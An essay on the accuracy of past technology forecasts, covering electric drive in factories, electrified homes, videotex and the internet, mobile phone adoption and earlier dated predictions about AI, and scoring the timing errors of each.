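The economist Paul David made this history famous by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Computers were spreading quickly in the 1980s, but productivity was growing slowly. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, wrote that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos were visible "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He thought such a delay was normal for this kind of technology and that the gains from computers might still come.

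The eventual gains from electrification were large. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that decade it rose 76 per cent, against 22 per cent for the private economy as a whole. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Industries that had electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital.

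But David and Wright reject the idea that technology alone explains the rise. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had been migrating to the United States. The First World War stopped this migration, and Congress then passed laws in 1921 and 1924 that kept most Europeans out. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully, and fewer workers left their jobs. Henry Ford's assembly line was spreading at the same time. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced each other, so it is hard to say what percentage of the rise came from each. Devine's 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, also discusses the historian Alfred Chandler's view that the gains coincided with the maturing of large companies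 run by salaried managers.

The table shows why a simple version of the electrical explanation fails. Electricity's share of factory drive rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points in the next decade, but output per hour rose by only 12 per cent in the first decade and by 72 per cent in the second. David's supporters can answer that the early motors mostly turned shafts, while many of the later ones drove single machines. This is plausible, but it can't be checked directly because nobody collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used.

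Manufacturers' reports give a rough idea of the size of the effect. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised them in 1901 and found that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. If every American factory had switched during the 1920s and gained that much, other causes would still have had to raise output per hour by a further 33 to 44 per cent to produce the total rise of 72 per cent. The reports probably came from satisfied customers, which would make them too high for the average factory. But a plant designed around unit drive from the start may have gained more than the ones Crocker heard about.

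### What the engineers expected

Slow diffusion does not show that forecasts were too fast. Motors took about 35 years to supply half of factory power, but this proves someone wrong only if they had expected something else. A technology can spread slowly and still spread faster than forecast. Suppose that someone in 1909 saw that the electric share of factory power had risen from 5 to 25 per cent in ten years and expected it to gain another 20 points every decade. She would have predicted 45 per cent for 1919 and 65 per cent for 1929, and both would have been too low. To show that forecasts were too fast, a historian has to find people who said in advance when electricity would spread.

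Devine quotes engineers who argued about unit drive at technical meetings, although none of them gave a year for its adoption. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines. By 1904 most observers thought that unit drive would eventually take over for nearly all large tools, and they were right. One engineer, G. S. Dunn, was "perfectly confident" that it would soon be adopted for even very small machines. Devine judges that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War, and a General Electric engineer was still defending group drive for many uses in 1926. If by "soon" Dunn meant within five years, his signed timing error was at least +10 years.

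Another prediction was more accurate. In 1895 a speaker expected small electric cranes to revolutionise the handling of materials, and in 1904 engineers were calling them an "inestimable boon". Devine points out that these engineers were enthusiasts, probably well ahead of ordinary practice. A few quotations chosen by a historian can't show how accurate engineers' forecasts were in general.

Manufacturers first sold electric motors by promising to save 20 to 60 per cent of a factory's coal bill. Where fuel made up 3 per cent of a product's total cost, even a 60 per cent saving would have cut that total by less than 2 per cent. Customers then discovered that the motors also raised output. If a factory makes 20 per cent more with the same workers and machines, the labour and machinery cost of each item falls by a sixth. The salesmen had foreseen the fuel saving but missed this much larger effect,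 which depended on how manufacturers reorganised their work.

This fits the consequence claim, but the mistake did not last long. Engineers were discussing the larger gains in 1895 and 1901, about two decades before those gains showed up in national statistics. The engineers knew what a motor could do for a factory, but most factories had not yet been rebuilt.

### Forecasts of the electric home

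Writers for the general public made broader claims about what electricity would do in the home. In 1886 William Preece, the Post Office engineer who had reportedly seen no need for the telephone, said that electric lighting was becoming a fashion in English homes. *Electricity as the Future*, a chapter in a book on how electricity entered the home, quotes him along with Arthur Kennelly, an associate of Edison's. Kennelly wrote in 1889 that the progress of electricity in the household was among its greatest triumphs, and he expected the American home to benefit from it most of all. Few people can have seen this progress themselves, since only 8 per cent of homes had electricity even in 1907. Neither Preece nor Kennelly gave a date, so their forecasts can't be scored on speed. Edison predicted that electricity would end night, end sleep and make men and women intellectual equals. It brought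 much less social change than he expected, at least in the case of sleep.

In 1900 Otis Mason, a curator at the Smithsonian Institution, made dated forecasts by describing the American home of 1950 for the Saturday Evening Post. The magazine's *How the 1950 Home Looked in 1900* counts more than 60 per cent of his predictions as correct. He foresaw homes with hidden wiring, thermostats, electric ranges, cooled food storage and electric mixers. But the magazine was judging its own contributor, and its count is generous about dates. Mason expected automatic cooling to be as common as heating, yet only about one American home in eight had any air conditioning in 1960.

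Mason was less accurate about how people would live with the machines. He expected most Americans still to have servants, although he had described appliances that would do some of the servants' work. He foresaw a direct effect of electricity but missed a second-order one. Electricity was only one reason for the decline of domestic service, however, since women could also find better-paid work elsewhere. He also made the opposite error of predicting too much change when he expected small automatic lifts to replace the stairs.

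In 1921 the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz described the world of 2021 for a Massachusetts newspaper, and Gizmodo reprinted much of the article a century later. He expected thermostats that would heat and cool a house, ovens with timers, and concerts brought into the home by wire or perhaps by radio. All of these arrived well before 2021, and about 40 per cent of American households owned a radio by 1930. As in the audits with a deadline, we can learn little about speed from successes like these.

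Two of Steinmetz's predictions are informative because they had still not come true at the deadline. He thought that simple, cheap electric cars would be available to almost everyone, but fewer than one in a hundred cars on American roads were electric in 2021. His optimism had some basis, since about a third of cars had been electric in 1900. He also thought that electricity would become too cheap to be worth metering. In 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, nearly 126.5 million of 132.7 million households paid for electricity, and 30.6 million of them had monthly bills of $250 or more. These errors support the idea that forecasters expect too much too soon, but the first is about a product that lost its market to petrol cars and the second is about price.

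### The revolution that did not come

Reformers in the 1920s expected electricity to change where people lived and worked, as the historian Thomas Hughes describes in *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* (Invention & Technology). They believed steam power had crowded workers into cities, because a factory had to be large enough to justify its engine and close enough to its coal. They thought industry would now spread out and country life would recover, because wires could carry power anywhere.

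In 1925 Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, proposed to his state's General Assembly a system called Giant Power, with huge power stations at the coal mines and lines that would supply small towns and farms on the way to the cities. He said electricity would reverse the concentration of industry and the growth of slums. Joseph Hart, a professor and magazine editor, thought it would let people return to a more natural way of life. The writer Lewis Mumford expected small automated plants in pleasant places. He also expected industrial power to move from the coal countries of Europe and North America to parts of Asia, Africa and South America that were rich in water power.

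Henry Ford invested in a version of the idea. By 1924 he had opened small water-powered factories in villages near Detroit, including one where 17 men made screws and carburettor parts and another where 350 men made valves. He said 500 or 1,000 men should be enough for any factory. But the parts went to his enormous plants at Highland Park and River Rouge. Hughes thinks the village factories would probably have shown a loss if Ford had counted unused property and unfinished projects.

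Most of the direct effects that Pinchot described came about. Electricity lit homes, cooked meals and milked cows, though most farmers had to wait for government help in the 1930s and 1940s. The reformers also understood the technology. Mumford pointed out that machines with their own motors no longer had to stand together around a belt, an advantage that made unit drive so productive. But most manufacturers used this freedom to build better large factories. In the cities, electric lifts and lighting allowed people to crowd into tall buildings, and electric trains brought in more workers. The large social effect that the reformers had predicted mostly failed to happen, and they had overlooked effects that pushed the other way.

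Hughes thinks the forecasters went wrong by assuming that society would adapt to the technology. Instead, people and companies with money invested in cities and large factories adapted electricity to their purposes. He already believed that social forces often determine technology, so the case suits his theory, but the growth of the cities is not in doubt.

The reformers could reply that nobody carried out their plans. Opponents defeated Giant Power, and the government turned down Ford's offer to develop the Tennessee River at Muscle Shoals, where he wanted a chain of small towns run on water power. Pinchot and Hart had both warned that the benefits depended on public control of the power network, and Mumford hoped that scientists and engineers would replace financiers. A forecast that depends on a policy isn't refuted if nobody adopts the policy. But the reformers evidently thought the future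 they described was likely, and nearly 80 per cent of farms had electricity by 1950 without a general revival of village industry.

The forecast was partly right. Devine found that utilities brought electricity to small manufacturers that could not afford power plants and had often rented shaft power along with their floor space. Many factories later moved out of city centres, partly because single-storey plants need a lot of cheap land. But they moved mostly to suburbs, and lorries and motorways were a large part of the reason.

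The idea was also older than the 1920s. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines*, found that since the early years of electric drives, people had hoped these would revive small businesses and craft shops. Electricity could rarely beat steam on energy cost then, so its supporters needed another reason to prefer it. A prediction that helps to sell a technology can survive for decades without coming true. Adjusting Pinchot's forecast in 1925 to predict more social change would have made it worse.

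## The internet and the mobile phone: forecasts, adoption and effects

Unlike most people who wrote about electric factories and homes, forecasters of home information services and mobile phones often gave both a number and a date, because telephone companies and governments had to decide how much to invest. Most of them expected home information services too soon, but some underestimated the number of mobile phone owners by a factor of more than a hundred.

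### Information services before the internet

In 1970 the engineer Paul Baran, who had invented one of the techniques the internet runs on, used the Delphi method to survey a panel of experts for the Institute for the Future, the organisation that Amara led. He asked about 30 or so services that people might receive through a home terminal. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979) reprints the list, which includes banking, shopping from a store's catalogue, films from a video library, ticket reservations, and a newspaper that each reader could customise. Nearly all of these services now exist. The list has no games, although by 1979 games were doing better than any other service on Prestel, the British Post Office's early information system.

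The panel was less accurate about time. *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975), Baran's published account, gives the panel's estimate that the industry would start in about 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year. In the same year Baran wrote a second article explaining why nothing had happened since the survey. A few small services such as CompuServe did open to the American public around 1980, so the starting date could generously be counted as correct. But Americans did not begin to use such services in large numbers until the mid-1990s, so the signed timing error is about +15 years.

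Engineers meanwhile developed cheaper systems that used the television set as a screen. Teletext broadcast pages of text one way. Videotex used a telephone line or cable, so the user could also send messages, shop or bank. Promoters promised that videotex would do almost everything except cure cancer, according to a passage that Davenport (2023) quotes in a history of the technology. According to Carey (1991), in *The Market for New Residential Services*, American companies forecast in the early 1980s that 4 million to 25 million homes would have videotex by 1990. In December 1990 about one million did, so even the lowest forecast was about four times the actual number.

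Hough and Associates had already checked one such forecast against the growth of earlier technologies. Consultants had suggested that Telidon, Canada's videotex system, could have 600,000 terminals by 1986. If there were 3,000 terminals in 1980, the number would have to grow 200-fold in six years, or by about 140 per cent a year. In the United States the number of telephones had grown by 80 per cent a year in its first five years, and the number of cars by 60 per cent. Television had grown by 320 per cent and computers by 300 per cent, so growth of that speed was possible but rare. Hough and Associates thought the forecast too optimistic, and Telidon never became a mass service.

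Elton (1991) points out a weakness of the method in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*. A comparison with the telephone and television assumes that the new service will succeed, so it can give only an upper limit. The harder question is whether people will want the service at all.

Elton thought forecasters had misunderstood what users needed. Companies designed videotex to deliver information, but users cared a great deal about sending messages to each other. He expected many new services to fail at first and to succeed much later than planned, in modified form. Policy also mattered, as in France, where the telephone authority gave terminals away and videotex spread to millions of homes.

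### The 1982 forecast of 40 per cent

The best-known forecast of home information services appears in *Teletext and Videotex in the United States* (1982), by John Tydeman, Hubert Lipinski and colleagues at the Institute for the Future. The study estimated that 40 per cent of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. In August 2000 the Census Bureau found that 41.5 per cent of households had internet access.

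Few forecasts made 18 years ahead come so close, but it is debatable whether this one was right. Videotex never caught on in the United States, and hardly anyone outside universities and the military had used the internet's forerunner in 1982. The forecast was wrong if judged by the product, but right if judged by what people could do with it. The latter standard seems fairer, because Tydeman and colleagues used "videotex" broadly, for any system that brings electronic information into the home.

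The match may also be partly luck. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, reported another estimate from the same study, that close to 40 per cent of households could be using one-way teletext by the early 1990s. Americans never took up teletext in large numbers, so that forecast failed. So many organisations published videotex forecasts that one of them was likely to come close to the eventual number of internet users.

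Lauren Weinstein, a reader of the New York Times story who had three teletext services at home as part of a trial, replied with a short-run forecast that describes the 1980s well. He doubted that advertisers would pay for crude screens of text, and he pointed out that families would not want to tie up their only telephone line. He also noted that most trials had been free, and he expected acceptance to fall when companies started charging. He warned that the services could divide people who could afford them from people who could not, a worry that returned in the 1990s as the "digital divide".

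### Scoring the social effects

Tydeman and colleagues also described life in the American home of 1998. They knew that a technology's largest effects might be unplanned, and gave television's psychological effects on children as an example. Pew Research Center later compared ten of their predictions with events and listed seven as successes. Pew was lenient about timing, since it asked whether a prediction sounded familiar three decades later, and it left out some predictions that journalists reported in 1982. The table scores thirteen predictions at two dates.

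| Expected by 1998 | By about 2000 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many people do much of their work at home on a terminal | No | Yes, since 2020 |
| Readers put together their own news | Rarely | Yes |
| Home systems send out data about the people who live there | Yes | Yes |
| New professions broker and manage information | Partly | Partly |
| Bank branches matter less, and large national banks emerge | Partly | Yes |
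| Homes receive music and video on demand | Rarely | Yes |
| People choose friends electronically, by interest rather than age or class | Partly | Partly |
| Families direct their children's schooling electronically | No | No, except in the pandemic |
| Home shoppers order goods that factories then make for them | No | Rarely |
| Citizens regularly vote from home on public questions | No | No |
| Hundreds of political slates replace the two-party system | No | No |
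| A home computer reorders the groceries by itself | No | Rarely |
| Old people rejoin their families because they can earn money at a terminal | No | No |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Information brokers, for instance, were meant to find a buyer the best deal on a used car. Websites now do this, but they count only if the prediction was about the service rather than the profession. The verdict on working at home is clearer. Carey reported that about 3 per cent of workers worked full time at home in 1989, most of them in manual trades such as knitting. In the 2000 census, about 3 per cent of workers worked mainly at home. The share reached about 18 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic.

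The forecast of adoption was almost exact, but the forecasters overestimated the technology's short-run effects. Only one of the thirteen had clearly happened by 2000, and five had by 2026. Most of those five came ten or twenty years late. On-demand video came only once connections were faster, and the number of American bank branches kept rising until about 2009.

Six of the thirteen predictions had still not come true on any scale in 2026. They mostly concern politics and family life, where Tydeman and colleagues, like the electrical reformers, expected too much change. But the list depends partly on journalists, who tend to choose the most striking predictions, so it probably contains a higher share of failed predictions than the study as a whole.

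### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

By the late 1990s, forecasters no longer doubted that people wanted to go online, and their most common error was to expect too much. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest network companies, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko compared such claims with the available data and found that traffic was roughly doubling each year.

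The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days had been nearly true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic on the main long-distance links in the United States grew about 100-fold, doubling about every 110 days. Traffic then returned to doubling once a year. Between the end of 1996 and the end of 2000, it rose from about 1,500 terabytes a month to between 20,000 and 35,000, an increase of 13- to 23-fold. Doubling every 100 days would have produced an increase of about 25,000-fold.

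CAIDA, an American group that measures the internet, used a short calculation to show that the claim was absurd. Doubling every 90 days for six years would multiply traffic by 16 million. Even 500 million people receiving 1.5 megabits a second around the clock would hardly produce that much traffic, and most people then had slow modems and used them for about an hour a day.

People believed the claim partly because nobody could easily check it. The US government closed its public backbone network in 1995, and the private companies that replaced it did not release their figures. Some executives also seem to have talked about the capacity of their networks, which was growing faster than the traffic.

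In laboratory studies, people usually underestimate exponential trends. Here, investors and officials overestimated growth by assuming that the rate of two exceptional years would last. But Odlyzko stressed that growth of 100 per cent a year was still unprecedented, so dismissing the boom altogether would also have been wrong.

### Third-generation mobile services

Mobile operators made a more expensive bet on data. In 2000, companies paid £22.5 billion in Britain and about €50 billion in Germany for licences to run third-generation (3G) networks, which could carry video and internet traffic as well as calls. Two of the six winners in Germany never offered a 3G service. In the United States, AT&T Wireless planned to launch in 13 cities, but in December 2002 it cut that to four and postponed the launch by six months, according to *McCaw/AT&T History*.

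The auction prices imply that bidders expected large revenues fairly soon, but they are a biased measure of what the industry expected, since the most optimistic bidder tends to win. A dated forecast is easier to score. In 1994 the writer Bill Eager predicted that American revenue from wireless data "could approach $10 billion annually by the year 2000", according to a passage in Elon University's collection. Operators did not earn that much from data until about 2006, so the timing error is about +6 years.

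RCR Wireless' *#TBT*, a look back at the trade news of 2001, reports that worldwide handset sales had risen 46 per cent in a year to 412.7 million, while the industry was still waiting for wireless data to take off. Wireless data took off after Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007.

### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

Forecasters were far too cautious about mobile phones from the start. According to an often-repeated story, AT&T asked the consulting firm McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones there would be in 2000, and McKinsey answered 900,000. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, in the newsletter So What?, gives this version and applies the figure to the whole world. Sisodia, a business professor writing earlier, in about 1994, attributed the figure to AT&T's own Bell Laboratories and applied it only to the United States.

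*McCaw/AT&T History* gives the most specific origin for the forecast. In 1981 the cable television owner Craig McCaw found the number in projections that AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. This is the best available source because regulatory filings leave a public record. McKinsey may have done the analysis behind the filing, but neither account that credits AT&T supports this.

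The FCC counted 109 million American mobile phone users in 2000, according to Time's *Shocker*, about 120 times AT&T's forecast. Operators launched the first commercial service in October 1983, and RCR Wireless reports that the industry had a million subscribers less than four years later. The United States therefore reached the number forecast for 2000 in about 1987, a timing error of −13 years.

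McCaw saw the same forecast as good news. Although it was far too low, it was high enough for him to act on profitably. He applied for licences, which cost about $4.50 for each resident of the area they covered, and used AT&T's figures to persuade banks to lend him money. In 1989 he paid $350 per resident for another company's licences, and in 1993 AT&T agreed to buy his company for $11.5 billion.

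Like AT&T, Motorola underestimated mobile phone adoption. In 1980 the company, whose engineer Marty Cooper had invented the handheld mobile phone, projected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets for 2000. Time magazine compares this with the national total, which exaggerates the error. But even if those markets had only a fifth of the country's users, its projection was too low by a factor of about 100.

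The mobile phone did not fit the pattern that solar power and nuclear fusion roughly followed, in which forecasts are too early before a technology is on sale and too late once it is growing fast. AT&T's and Motorola's forecasts were much too low, even though they were made before commercial cellular service began in the United States. The companies may have imagined more customers like the small number of businesses that already used radio telephones in cars, and so missed everyone who would buy a cheaper and smaller phone.

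#### Why the forecasts stayed too low

Forecasters were slow to stop underestimating mobile phone adoption. RCR Wireless' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts* reports a 1995 forecast of 80 million American mobile users by 2000, a number the country passed in 1999. Gregson's *Lehman Brothers Revises Wireless Growth Estimates for the Positive* reports that the investment bank's analysts sharply raised their long-term forecast because growth had exceeded it.

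In the mid-1990s, Kelly reviewed a decade of these errors for the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, in *Forecasting the mobile communications market*. He found that equipment makers, operators and consultants had consistently underestimated the market. His main explanation was that growth had two peaks. Forecasters expected growth to slow after an early burst, as it does on an S-curve, but in nearly every country it sped up again from 1993. In Germany it sped up when digital networks replaced analogue ones, and in the Philippines when new competitors brought prices down.

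The logistic equation shows how this can happen. If a share s of the population has a phone and a share K might ever want one, the yearly growth rate is

r × (1 − s / K)

where r is the growth rate when almost nobody has one. Suppose that r is 50 per cent, that only 5 per cent of people might want a phone at its current price, and that 4 per cent already have one. Growth will be 10 per cent a year and falling, and the market will look nearly full. If a cheaper handset raises K to 50 per cent, growth jumps to 46 per cent. Sisodia reported a milder version of this in the United States, where the growth in subscribers dipped to 32 per cent in 1992 and recovered to 46 per cent in 1993.

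Carey found similar jumps elsewhere. Cable television took about two decades to reach 10 per cent of American homes, which it did by 1973. Satellites then made it cheaper to distribute new channels, and by 1990 more than 55 per cent of homes had cable. A forecaster who fits one S-curve to the early data assumes that the number of potential customers will stay the same.

#### Phones in poorer countries

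At the end of 1994 the world had about 55 million mobile phones, roughly one for every 100 people. Kelly noticed that people in Cambodia, and to a lesser extent in Thailand, were buying a mobile as their first telephone. This became common in countries where the state telephone company had built few lines. Sub-Saharan Africa had about two mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 and about 45 in 2010, when only about a third of its people had electricity at home. Subscriptions are a rough measure of users, since some people have several and some families share one phone.

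As with the electric motor, the speed of adoption does not by itself show that forecasts were wrong. Kelly's finding about underestimates covers the world market, with no separate figures for poor countries. Planners who expected mobile phones to spread the way fixed lines did would probably have forecast far lower adoption than occurred.

### Later effects, and who predicted them

Social media, teenage depression and mobile money are among the effects that people most often say nobody foresaw. Yet there were clear predictions about social media decades earlier. *CATV Technology for Citizen Feedback*, a Canadian government report, describes a popular scenario, which it links to a 1971 book, of citizens using two-way cable for electronic town meetings and instant referenda. The political theorist Benjamin Barber was more pessimistic in the magazine Channels (early 1982), where a line on the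 contents page read "Wired Republic may prove hazardous to democracy". Tydeman and colleagues warned in the same year of "new dangers of manipulation or social engineering" for political or economic gain. They also thought that people who chose their own news would no longer need it to be objective.

Optimism was common later, when people began to use the internet. Book and Frontani found that one of the main themes in predictions from 1993 to 1995 was that it would create a more democratic world. According to Quartz, Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a personalised newspaper, the "Daily Me", in the same period. Both hopes and fears about the internet's political effects were in print, but none of these writers estimated the size of the effect.

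Social media's effect on political polarisation is hard to measure, so forecasts of it are hard to score. Before the 2018 American elections, economists paid some Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, and those users became less polarised in their opinions on policy. In 2020, researchers working with Facebook's owner, Meta, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months and found no significant change in polarisation. These experiments compare individuals over weeks or months, so they cannot detect an effect on everyone at once, such as politicians changing how they campaign because their voters are online. American politics had also been growing more polarised for decades before Facebook opened in 2004.

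#### Teenagers' mental health

In 2011, 28 per cent of American high-school students said in a national survey that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless in the past year, and by 2021 the figure was 42 per cent. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames the smartphone and social media, which spread among teenagers in those years. Critics answer that the correlation between a teenager's screen use and well-being is tiny. One analysis of large surveys found that digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Haidt's supporters reply that a small average can hide serious harm to some girls, and that a teenager who gives up her phone still has friends who use theirs.

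The closest early prediction was Tydeman and colleagues' remark that electronic friendships might break ties with traditional peer groups. They did not mention depression or single out teenagers. If Haidt is right, this is a strong case of forecasters missing an important effect, even though they already had the example of television and children. If his critics are right, there was little effect to predict, and a 1995 forecast of a large one would have been a false alarm.

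#### Mobile money

Mobile money lets people store and send money with a basic phone, without a bank account. The Kenyan operator Safaricom launched the best-known service, M-Pesa, in 2007, and most Kenyan adults came to use it. Baran put cashless transactions first on his list in 1970. He imagined a terminal in a home that already had banking, whereas the main users of mobile money were people whom banks had never served. M-Pesa's designers also misjudged how people would use it. They ran their first trial to help people repay small loans, but customers used it to send money to one another.

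Mobile money's direct effect was clearly to make sending money quicker and cheaper, but economists disagree about its second-order effects. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted about 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2 per cent, out of extreme poverty. Critics argue that this estimate neglects the costs, including debt from the digital loans that followed and profits that flowed to foreign shareholders.

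### The numerical forecasts together

In two of the forecasts below, American industry underestimated how many people would carry a mobile phone in 2000 and overestimated what they would spend on data.

| Forecast | Horizon | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baran's panel, 1970: a home information industry starts in 1980 | 10 years | Wide use from the mid-1990s | Too early, about +15 years |
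| American companies, early 1980s: 4–25 million videotex homes in 1990 | under 10 years | About 1 million | Too high |
| Tydeman and colleagues, 1982: teletext in close to 40% of homes by the early 1990s | about 10 years | Never widely used | Too high |
| Tydeman and colleagues, 1982: two-way services in 40% of homes by 2000 | 18 years | 41.5% had internet access | About right, through a different technology |
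| Tydeman and colleagues, 1982: thirteen social effects by 1998 | 16 years | One by 2000, five by 2026 | Too early, with several false alarms |
| UUNET, 1998: traffic doubles every 100 days | none given | Doubled about once a year | Too high |
| Eager, 1994: nearly $10 billion a year from US wireless data by 2000 | 6 years | Reached in about 2006 | Too early, about +6 years |
| Motorola, 1980: 207,399 phones in ten US markets in 2000 | 20 years | Probably tens of millions | Too low |
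| AT&T, by 1981: 900,000 US mobile subscribers in 2000 | about 19 years | 109 million; 900,000 reached in about 1987 | Too low, about −13 years |
| EMCI, 1995: 80 million US mobile users by 2000 | 5 years | 109 million; 80 million reached in 1999 | Too low, about −1 year |

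## Forecasts made in earlier waves of AI

Researchers began predicting the future of AI in the 1950s, decades before companies had many AI products to sell. Most of their forecasts that gave dates are therefore about what AI would be able to do, which the speed claim doesn't cover. Forecasts of adoption came later, mainly from companies promoting a product. A few surveys and panels considered how AI would affect society.

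### Simon and Newell's ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave a lecture he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. The lecture made four predictions for the next ten years, which are reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true | Signed timing error (years) |
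|---|---|---|
| A computer is the world's chess champion | 1997 | +30 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, the mid-2020s on a strict one | +29 to nearly +60 |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Perhaps the 1990s | about +30 |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them | Not by 2026 | at least +59 |

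Only the chess prediction can be dated clearly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but people had posed the problem, and Simon expected a computer to discover the theorem as well as prove it. The music prediction is harder to date. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a computer's imitation of Bach for Bach's own work, but Simon had said in his lecture that a competent judge already found one computer's music aesthetically interesting.

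Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998), and said he would make them again. His dates were wrong by decades, so he may have been thinking of the direction of progress.

Simon is even better known for saying that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite his 1965 book on automation, but Muehlhauser (2016) traces the sentence to 1960. The forecast was far too early from either date, though Simon expected only a moderate change in who did what work. He said people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage over machines, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face.

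Other pioneers also gave dates that were too early. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any human in about 1994, which was 15 years later than his first date, although he was not describing quite the same machine. Also in 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers accused the journalist, Brad Darrach, of inventing quotations.

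These famous forecasts were not typical of the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent, the largest group, expected it to take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022.

Some well-informed people were openly sceptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In the same article he warned that most prophecies are too conservative, because people assume progress is linear while science tends to grow exponentially. Muehlhauser thinks that someone who had spent more than 40 hours studying the field in the 1960s would probably have sided with the sceptics.

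### Who chooses to make predictions

The well-known quotations come from researchers who chose to make predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a larger collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. They also tested the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

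Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, but it came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so the same person could appear as an expert in one row and a non-expert in another. Darrach, the Life journalist, counted as an expert. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them, the two groups' predictions looked different from each other.

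| Group | Predicted human-level AI in 10–25 years | Predicted it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The numbers of people are small, but the pattern is what we would expect if optimists are more likely to join the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that someone who thinks human-level AI is close is more likely to become an AI researcher, and that an AI researcher who thinks so is more likely to work on general AI, meaning systems that can do most things people can. AI researchers of both kinds also make most of the predictions, including 29 of the 41 statements since 2000 in the collection. The median date predicted by researchers on general AI was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers.

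People who volunteer a prediction may also favor early dates, because these are more interesting to publish. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) puts this effect at less than a decade. Pessimists may also stop making predictions. The collection contains only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, after the early forecasts had failed.

The gap between groups does not prove that the optimists were biased, because they may have known more. The journalist Dylan Matthews makes this point in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He knew people who staked their careers on AI in the 2010s. He thought this was a bad choice at the time, and now admits that it turned out well. An analyst who added two decades to the optimists' dates in 2015 to correct for selection might have made them less accurate.

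The collection also shows a weak tendency to name dates about 20 years away. Of 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead. This habit would produce errors in both directions. If an event happens in year T, and someone in year y predicts it for year y + 20, the signed timing error is

T − y − 20

If an event happens in 2026, a 1966 forecast that it was 20 years away was 40 years too early, and the same forecast made in 2016 was 10 years too late. A run of past forecasts that were too early therefore does not show that the latest one is too early.

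*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements about AI often come from different ideas of how history works. It describes the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and in 1909 expected technological progress to become almost infinitely fast by 2025.

### Capability forecasts from the 2010s

The errors became more mixed in the 2010s. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander scored their median forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six that were too early and six that were too late, so the forecasts look unbiased.

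The two kinds of error occurred in forecasts for different years, however. The researchers had expected nine of the milestones by 2022. AI reached one on time, by winning at poker, and three up to a year late. By 2023 it had not reached the other five, which included folding laundry and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. The six milestones that AI reached early, such as transcribing speech as well as a person, had all been expected in 2026 and came four or five years sooner.

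The errors were much larger for two long-range forecasts about mathematics. The researchers expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of the best journals in 2066. AI systems had done both by 2026, at least 25 years earlier than forecast for the Putnam and about 40 years earlier for the theorems.

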